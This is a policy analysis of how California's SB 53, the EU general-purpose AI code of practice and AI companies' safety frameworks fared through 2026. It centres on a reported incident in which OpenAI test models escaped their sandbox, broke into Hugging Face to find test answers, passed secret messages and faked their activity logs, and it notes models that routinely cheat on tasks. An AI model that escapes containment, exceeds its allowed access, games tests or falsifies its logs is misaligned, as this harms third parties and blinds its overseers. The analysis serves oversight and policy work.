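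They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for strict regulation, which seems right. A legal minimum would apply to its rivals too, so Anthropic could pause without falling behind. Under SB 53, by contrast, the company with the most demanding framework takes on the most legal risk. In August 2026, OpenAI urged California to toughen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

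### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came on February 5, 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, says the company wasn't certain the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out. The model had completed 80% of the attack scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, while its predecessor had completed 53%.

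A High rating triggers safeguards. OpenAI described at length how it would stop people from misusing the model, but the dispute is about the danger that the model itself might deceive OpenAI's staff or sabotage their research during internal use. In a note near the end of the system card, OpenAI wrote that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity required safeguards against this danger. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

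The difference mattered because OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards of this kind. OpenAI concedes in the system card that its monitoring, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been good enough. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore violating SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI said the substitute tests and its internal experts had found no long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and didn't find the wording ambiguous.

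Even if OpenAI's interpretation is correct, the company could have fixed the wording before the release, since SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks. Instead, it explained what it had meant in the same document that announced the model, and promised to be clearer in future versions.

The case also shows that detecting a possible violation is a separate problem from proving one. The Midas Project found the discrepancy within days because OpenAI had published both its framework and the system card. But no independent body could decide what the clause meant before OpenAI released the model. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex followed in the months these accounts cover.

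### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, intended to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of both SB 53 and the EU code of practice. The Preparedness Framework still sets out the company's own approach. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the new framework.

The new document is in some ways more demanding than one might expect. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels until it has added safeguards that sufficiently reduce them. This resembles the deployment half of the Seoul promise, and SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the framework that contains it. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, as it does under the Preparedness Framework, and here it uses a "holistic judgment".

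The framework also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but a year later it included manipulation, a closely related risk, in the legal document. SB 53 doesn't count manipulation as a catastrophic risk, so the EU code is the likelier reason for including it. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and hasn't defined any tiers for it.

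OpenAI's framework describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that each tier comes with its own mitigations, but the framework's tables contain only descriptions and examples. In its section on mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate" ones, and it says only that it "may" ask outside experts for input.

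In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

The wording gives OpenAI some room to argue. OpenAI says in the framework that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details" of its assessments when it launches a model, but it doesn't explicitly say that those details will include the tier. Readers could also work out Astra's cyber tier, because Tier 3 closely matches the Critical level that OpenAI had already announced. They can't do this for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess it. So the law seems to have led OpenAI to write down how it would rate this risk, but not to publish a rating.

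Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The suit is about the July attack on Hugging Face, not GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing tiers. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on the violation of another statute.

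The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. If the state wins on that basis, a voluntary safety policy will carry more legal risk than the two-document strategy accounts for, because a company could be liable for what it told the public in any document.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Google faced a similar accusation in February 2026. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the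 update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is plausible, but the higher score doesn't prove it, since the same model can score higher when it reasons for longer.

In August 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually exact rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the rule didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 wasn't yet law, so xAI risked only criticism. The same release today could violate the law if the rule were in the framework xAI uses to comply. Numerical limits are the easiest promises for a prosecutor to enforce, so a cautious lawyer would most want to remove those.

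Meta had made a more far-reaching promise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison made shortly before SB 53 took effect, describes a framework with three levels of risk. Meta could release a model at the lowest level but not one at the middle level, and it had to stop development at the highest. SB 53 would let Meta delete that last rule if it published the change and a justification. Gallagher's cases don't include Meta or Microsoft, but that isn't evidence that either company has complied.

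### Law or competition?

The timing suggests that SB 53 was not the reason Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. By December 2025, Anthropic had named a different document as its framework under the law. The pause commitment therefore carried little risk under SB 53 when Anthropic dropped it two months later, so fear of the statute would have been a weak reason to remove it. The law may still have made the decision easier, because Anthropic could point to another document that met its legal duties.

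Companies were also loosening their frameworks before the law existed. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI made its decision on persuasion a month earlier. Both changes fit a pattern in which companies weaken a commitment when it is about to become hard to keep.

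The law's influence is easier to see where a company's text matches the statute. In its legal framework, OpenAI promises an annual review and a public explanation of material changes within 30 days, both of which SB 53 requires. The lists of risks in the new documents also follow legal definitions. These changes improve coverage and accountability, though they mostly concern what a company must write down.

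The law may also make companies less candid, an effect that is harder to see. In October 2024 Anthropic volunteered that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. Under SB 53, a company that made such an admission about its legal framework would give the attorney general evidence of a violation. OpenAI's claim that its wording was ambiguous is what one would expect from a company in that position. Two cases from different companies can't establish a trend.

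There is little sign so far that companies have stopped revising their frameworks. Anthropic published four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and the end of 2025, and another five between February and July 2026. Some of the recent changes made the policy more specific. Version 3.0 set a threshold at models that could "significantly help" a team make a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need. The new threshold is clearer, but a model probably has to be more capable to reach it. But all of these revisions were to the voluntary policy, so they don't show how quickly a company will revise a framework it is legally bound to follow.

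The best baseline for measuring further change is the December 2025 scoring of twelve developers' frameworks, in which the median score was about 18%. Anyone who repeats it will have to decide which document to score. Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework could score quite differently, and only the compliance framework's score would measure what SB 53 requires of Anthropic.

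## Did the law keep up when capabilities jumped in 2026?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months, and a state official said the event fell below the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI changed how it trains and monitors its models within weeks. But as of early December, neither OpenAI nor the California legislature appears to have changed the text of its rules.

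### The July incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models escaped and, without being told to attack another company, attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might be storing the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed incidents of their own. In Anthropic's case, three Claude models gained access to real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is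 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Was it a "critical safety incident"?

Developers in California must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois define the term in the same words, so any gap in California's definition also exists in theirs. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under this definition.

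Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, death or injury from loss of control over a model, and harm on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The July incident injured nobody, and the known financial damage was limited.

The remaining category concerns deception. It requires no harm, but it has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

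- The model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.
- The way it happened demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to pass the test. A report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research provided some of the missing evidence in late August. Mission Local writes that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking the records a developer uses to check on a model is one of the clearest ways to deceive that developer, so the case for deception is stronger now than in July.

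The evaluation exclusion applies only if the test was designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. That makes it narrower than some press coverage suggests, such as KQED's statement that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena think an attack on a real company arguably falls outside the exclusion.

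They consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because a break-in with little damage is far less serious than mass casualties. That reading is reasonable, but the condition is about risk, not damage, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A company's lawyer could reply that every more capable model increases this risk a little, and that the law doesn't define how much of an increase is material.

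Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law requires a report to include little more than the date and a brief summary. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were more detailed, but OpenAI set their limits. METR and Redwood could study only an 18-day period, even though OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards were.

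### Waiting for someone to get hurt

If the same models had escaped in the same way but broken into a hospital's systems, and the disruption had injured a patient, the developer would have had to report a loss of control within 15 days. The models' behavior and the developer's failure to contain them would have been the same as in July except for the target, which the developer didn't choose in either case.

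A definition based on harm therefore misses many warnings that could help prevent a disaster, and captures events the government would learn about anyway. Arnold and Llerena argue that it also makes little sense to require proof that an incident points to a larger danger before anyone has to report it, because officials need the reports to find that out.

They would base reporting on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. Good candidates would be events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or show a failure of safety or security. The July incident would meet all three criteria.

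A broader definition could also overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena respond that a short report takes little work, so the law can require one for many kinds of events and keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. This works well for break-ins at other companies, which should be rare, but less well for unexpected behavior in general, since METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Someone would have to decide which cheating must be reported and revise that decision as models change, which is one reason they favor giving an agency limited rulemaking power.

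### When looking for danger creates a duty

A law can also discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but it sets no minimum standard for those assessments.

A company that tests its unreleased model carefully can look more dangerous than one that doesn't, even if their models are equally dangerous. One company might spend a month testing, discover that its model can escape from a secure environment, and have to include this in its summary to the state. Another might run a few easy tests, find nothing, and send a reassuring summary. Arnold and Llerena warn that this gives companies a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. They suggest setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies submit some findings in anonymous,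 aggregated form, so that no company suffers for finding a problem.

The same concern is a good reason to keep some exclusion for evaluations. If developers had to file a report every time they deliberately provoked a model into deceiving them, they might stop running those tests. That argument applies poorly to the July incident, which began in a test but continued beyond it.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

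OpenAI's framework had a similar weakness. The April 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capabilities. The general rule also requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, although the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about whether some of these applied earlier. When the July incident happened, OpenAI had not placed any model at the Critical level and was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

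Astra, the model that did reach the Critical level, was not involved in the incident. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

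On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws by itself, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

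In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In tests where people try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident. In a simulation OpenAI based on that incident, Sol without its production safeguards tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed both tests, and Astra still did not refuse about one in twelve harmful requests before any other protections applied.

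### Did OpenAI keep its pledge to halt?

In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI also pledges to stop further development of any model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The large run restarted on August 28, four days before OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

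Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends on when the pledge began to apply. If it applied only from September 1, OpenAI never had to halt, because it announced the rating and the safeguards together. Under that reading, though, a company can choose when its pledge takes effect by choosing when to announce a rating. If the pledge applied from August 7, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, the smaller-scale work is harder to justify, unless OpenAI had already specified its new standards. It may have done so in time, since it wrote on August 18 that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks.

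OpenAI nevertheless delayed valuable work without any American law requiring it to. It attributed the two-week pause to the July incident, but the slowdown on Astra to the framework. The slowdown is some evidence that a voluntary threshold can influence a company even when keeping to it is expensive.

### The rewrite that has not appeared

On August 18, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a finished version by early December, so it is unclear whether the revision tightened or loosened the old text. The new practices OpenAI has announced and the language it has used since give some indication.

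| Subject | April 2025 framework, or practice before August 2026 | What OpenAI has announced since |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring during training | Focused on the work OpenAI considered most risky | Required for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at Sol's level or above |
| Response to an alert | No deadline announced | Staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes |
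| Safeguards during development | Required at the Critical level | Safety documentation should come before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run |
| Halting development | Required at the Critical level until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | OpenAI will slow or stop when going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk" |

The monitoring changes are a clear case of hardening. They are specific, and OpenAI estimates that they add about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. The documentation proposal could be more important, because OpenAI would have to argue that training was safe even when a model had not reached the Critical level. But OpenAI calls the proposal "initial guidelines" and describes a full safety case, a structured argument with evidence about a system's risks, as something to work toward.

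The language on halting is less reassuring. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) made the statement about unacceptable risk on OpenAI's behalf and cited the existing framework as requiring it. The statement covers more situations than the old clause, including risks without a written threshold. It also lets OpenAI decide what is unacceptable, without setting a capability level in advance. If this wording replaces the old clause in the new framework, OpenAI's pledge will become broader but easier to avoid.

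OpenAI may also have fewer people to carry out the framework. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI promised to rewrite its voluntary document, not the Frontier Governance Framework it uses to comply with SB 53, so the law's 30-day deadline for explaining changes may not apply. OpenAI's quick response in August shows how fast it can change its own practices, but it is weak evidence of how fast a company will revise a framework that a state can enforce.

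### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to request changes to the law.

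Lehane's September article added that a company whose model breaks into another organization should have to notify that organization promptly in writing. This would have helped Hugging Face, whose chief executive had called on August 3 for mandatory disclosure of such hacks. But OpenAI's definition fits its own accident so closely that it would not cover a model that falsified its logs without leaving the company's network. Arnold and Llerena's broader test would probably cover that case.

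Several critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said stricter rules could become a "moat" that protects large developers from smaller rivals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, while lobbying against state requirements, OpenAI had itself written to Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage companies often could not.

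The moat argument is weak as long as SB 53's main duties apply only to companies above its revenue threshold. It would be stronger if the legislature lowered that threshold. Kimura himself thought the rules could help OpenAI commercially and still be necessary.

Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that the announcements were good publicity, since OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing down. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's claim to have supported the law "a little funny", because he remembered how the company had behaved at the time. But he welcomed the proposal. He wrote that policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before its release, and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI.

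### Wiener's view and the legislature's response

In July, Senator Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, but that his work wasn't finished because AI was changing so fast. By September he was more critical of the compromise behind it, and told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident because it had several ways to trigger a report. He was running for Congress by then and had a political interest in being proved right, but Calvin and a former OpenAI employee also thought that the veto had delayed the state.

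Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the process is slow. The state's Department of Technology will recommend updates annually (California Governor's Office, 2025), with the first recommendations due in January 2027. The legislature must pass a bill to adopt any of them.

An earlier draft of SB 53 allowed faster changes by letting the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. A California Legislature analysis shows that amendments replaced this power with recommendations from the department on the law's scope. The power would not have closed the gap in July, because OpenAI was already covered and the problem was the definition of an incident.

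OpenAI asked for the changes in the last days of the legislative session, and the legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53 before the session ended. Newsom signed two related bills in September. SB 813 sets up a process, which Senator McNerney's office describes as voluntary, for independent organizations to assess AI systems. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Both bills could make a later audit requirement easier to carry out, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

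In late October, legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing and called for broader safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). New bills followed on December 7. *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (KTVU, 2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. The Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). These proposals would bring back versions of the shutdown requirements and mandatory audits that California dropped in 2024 and 2025.

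### Which moved faster?

| Date | OpenAI | California |
|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2026 | Discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face | SB 53 has been in force since January 1 |
| August 7 | Can't rule out that Astra is Critical; slows its development | |
| August 10 | | Official testifies that the incident was below the reporting threshold |
| August 18 | Announces new safeguards and a rewrite of its framework | |
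| August 21 | Asks for a stricter SB 53 | Legislature is in the last days of its session |
| August 28 | Restarts its large training run | |
| September 1 | Declares Astra Critical and safe to release | |
| September | Publishes initial guidelines for training | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| November 16 | Announces a pilot with outside assessors | Attorney general sues OpenAI under older, broader laws |
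| December 7 | No finished rewrite apparent | Lawmakers introduce new safety bills |
| January 2027 | | SB 813 takes effect; first recommendations on updating SB 53 are due |

OpenAI announced its new safeguards four weeks after it disclosed the incident. California took about twenty weeks to introduce bills, none of which had passed. The company was faster to change its practices, but its written framework has been almost as slow to change as the statute.

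The delay in Sacramento is only partly a case of technology overtaking a fixed legal definition. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident was already narrow when Newsom signed it in September 2025. A model that escaped and caused no injury would probably have gone unreported on the day the law took effect. The legislature's calendar then kept this gap open through the autumn. California had no reporting requirement for such incidents before SB 53, so codification did not replace a better voluntary rule.

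Because companies can revise voluntary frameworks quickly, they can also remove commitments more easily. The Future of Life Institute's most recent AI Safety Index, cited by KQED, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. OpenAI could drop its halt pledge in the next version of its Preparedness Framework, but it would have to persuade the legislature to shorten the list of incidents in SB 53, which is currently too short.

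## What changed as the EU turned codes of practice into legal tools?

Unlike the American states, the European Union paired a few broad legal duties with a code of practice that shows one way to meet them. The duties, set out in its AI Act, apply to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and the code was finished in July 2025. The code includes a version of the Seoul promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are too high. No American state has enacted a version of that promise. But shortly before the EU's older code on disinformation gained legal force, platforms dropped almost a third of the measures they had signed up to.

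### What the Act requires and what signing gives

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Under Article 53, companies that put such models on the EU market must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires companies to test models "with systemic risk," assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

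Article 55 doesn't specify any particular test or level of acceptable risk. In EU product safety law, which the AI Act resembles, European standards bodies usually supply such details. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that Article 56 leaves them to a code of practice for general-purpose models. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to companies whose models pose systemic risk, and its drafters assumed there would be between 5 and 15 such companies.

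Under Article 55, regulators presume that a company complies with the Act only if it follows a harmonized standard, the formal kind that European standards bodies write. Following the code does not earn that presumption, and according to the objectives in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* therefore overstates what a company gets by signing when it describes a "presumption of conformity" for those that follow the code.

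The main benefit of signing the code is a more predictable regulator. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* promises that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. The Commission may also take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Only signatories can join a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that is meant to promote consistent interpretation of the code. Most have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*.

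Companies that don't sign the code must prove compliance by other means. The Commission's guidelines suggest that they compare their own measures with the code's and explain any gaps. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that non-signers may face closer scrutiny.

Suppose two companies are about to release similar models. One has signed the code and hired outside testers, as the code describes, so it can answer the AI Office by pointing to the relevant measure. The other hasn't signed and has used only its own staff. It may still comply with the Act, but it must persuade the AI Office that its internal tests were good enough, and officials will probably judge those tests against the code even though the company rejected it.

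### From the first draft to the final text

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. The first draft appeared on November 14, 2024, and the final version on July 10, 2025, two months later than planned.

| Provision | First draft (November 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
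|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluation | Independent experts assess risks and safeguards | Outside assessment before release, with exceptions | Outside evaluation of the model before release, with two exceptions |
| Named risks | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; manipulation; automated AI research; large-scale discrimination | The first four; discrimination only for possible consideration | The same four, plus a required search for others |
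| Publication | "Appropriate" transparency about risks | Information relevant to public understanding, where necessary | A summary of the framework, where necessary; the AI Office gets the full text |

The drafters kept third-party evaluation, although California and New York both dropped comparable requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the final rule requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators assess its model, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the signatory can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and a version with few safeguards.

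The drafters did not define how much access is adequate. An evaluator who gets one week with the public version of a model will learn little about what a thief could do with the underlying weights. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office has since held on who counts as qualified and independent. The requirement's strength will depend largely on guidance of this kind.

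The list of named risks became shorter. The code dropped large-scale discrimination from the list, over the objections of civil society groups, and reclassified automated AI research as a capability that companies should consider as a source of risk. Anthropic, which signed the code, still lists automated AI research as a risk in its own right in its voluntary policy, so the code is less explicit than that policy on this point.

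The final text partly makes up for this by requiring a company to list the risks its model could pose, analyze them, and decide which are systemic. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the areas the company must consider: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Discrimination could therefore return as a threat to fundamental rights, but the company decides whether to treat it as a systemic risk, whereas it must assess the four named risks in any case.

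The code requires companies to publish less than SB 53 does. A signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office receives unredacted copies of the framework and every update within five business days of their adoption. European officials can therefore see what a company promised, but the public may depend on SB 53 for a fuller version.

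The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final chapter has ten. The drafters merged several commitments, so the count is a poor measure of what changed.

### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on the first list of signatories, published on August 1, 2025. The list included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no leading Chinese developer. The total of 26 is a poor measure of support for the safety chapter, because many of the other signatories were small companies that don't build models with systemic risk.

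Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it restricted innovation, created legal uncertainty, and went beyond the AI Act. Meta remained subject to the Act but gave up the predictability that the code offered.

xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It called the copyright rules an overreach. A skeptic could take xAI's signature as a sign that the safety chapter demands little. But copyright rules affect the data that a company needs for every model it trains, so a company could find the safety chapter demanding and still object to it less.

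The European Commission seems satisfied with the response to the code. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that most of the relevant companies have signed the code and are implementing it.

### Was the code more than existing practice?

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most detailed comparison of the code with companies' existing practices. The researchers searched the safety frameworks, model reports and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages resembling each measure. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures, but did not try to determine whether any company would comply with the code.

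The mapping makes it hard to argue that European officials invented the code's requirements. METR's comparison of company policies is further evidence, since it found capability thresholds in nine of them and security measures for model weights in eleven.

Still, a code can be stricter than any company's existing policy even if it contains only familiar measures. One developer may have described outside testing, another a schedule for reviewing its framework, and a third how its board oversees risk. A company that signs the code has to do all three. The difference can be large. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, described earlier, scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8% and 34%, far below what a company combining its peers' best practices would have earned.

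The mapping has two other limits. It doesn't separate firm commitments from passages that only discuss a subject, so "we may seek outside input" and "outside testers must approve" could both count as relevant. Stelling and colleagues also used the third draft, so their results don't cover the last four months of changes.

The code's additions are easier to see beside the Seoul commitments, which many of the same companies had signed in 2024.

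| Subject | Seoul commitments | Final safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Where the company finds it appropriate | Required, with two exceptions |
| Unacceptable risk | Don't develop or deploy the model | Don't go ahead until the risk is acceptable |
| Safeguards | Describe how the company will keep risk below its thresholds | Also describe the safeguards needed at each risk tier |
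| Forecasts | None | Estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| Changes to the framework | Give public reasons | Keep a changelog; review at least every 12 months after a model's release |
| The company's own lapses | No duty to record them | Record each lapse and the reason for it |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

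The biggest difference from American law is in the row on unacceptable risk. A signatory must judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, which SB 53 does not require. If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again. As in the Seoul commitments, the company chooses its own criteria, but it must justify them to the AI Office.

The code probably explains why OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to hold back a model with unacceptable risks. OpenAI's text also shows how loosely a company can read the code. Signatories are supposed to give at least a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each risk tier, and the code seems to require tiers for all four named risks. OpenAI's published tables list no safeguards and leave out manipulation, one of the four risks, though OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller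 version.

The forecasting duty has no counterpart in SB 53. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Such a forecast could have been useful before Astra, because OpenAI would have had to tell officials when it expected a model with more dangerous cyber capabilities. But the code allows a wide range of dates and sets no penalty for a bad forecast.

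The drafters also tried to make companies more willing to admit mistakes. One recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The yearly review must cover every time the company departed from its framework, so an admission like Anthropic's in 2024 about its late evaluations would be routine. But a company that expects an investigation may still have lawyers help word its records.

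### The first months of enforcement

The Commission could not use its enforcement powers for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to a model to test it, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The AI Office still prefers to discuss a company's practices informally, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses the formal powers when those discussions aren't enough.

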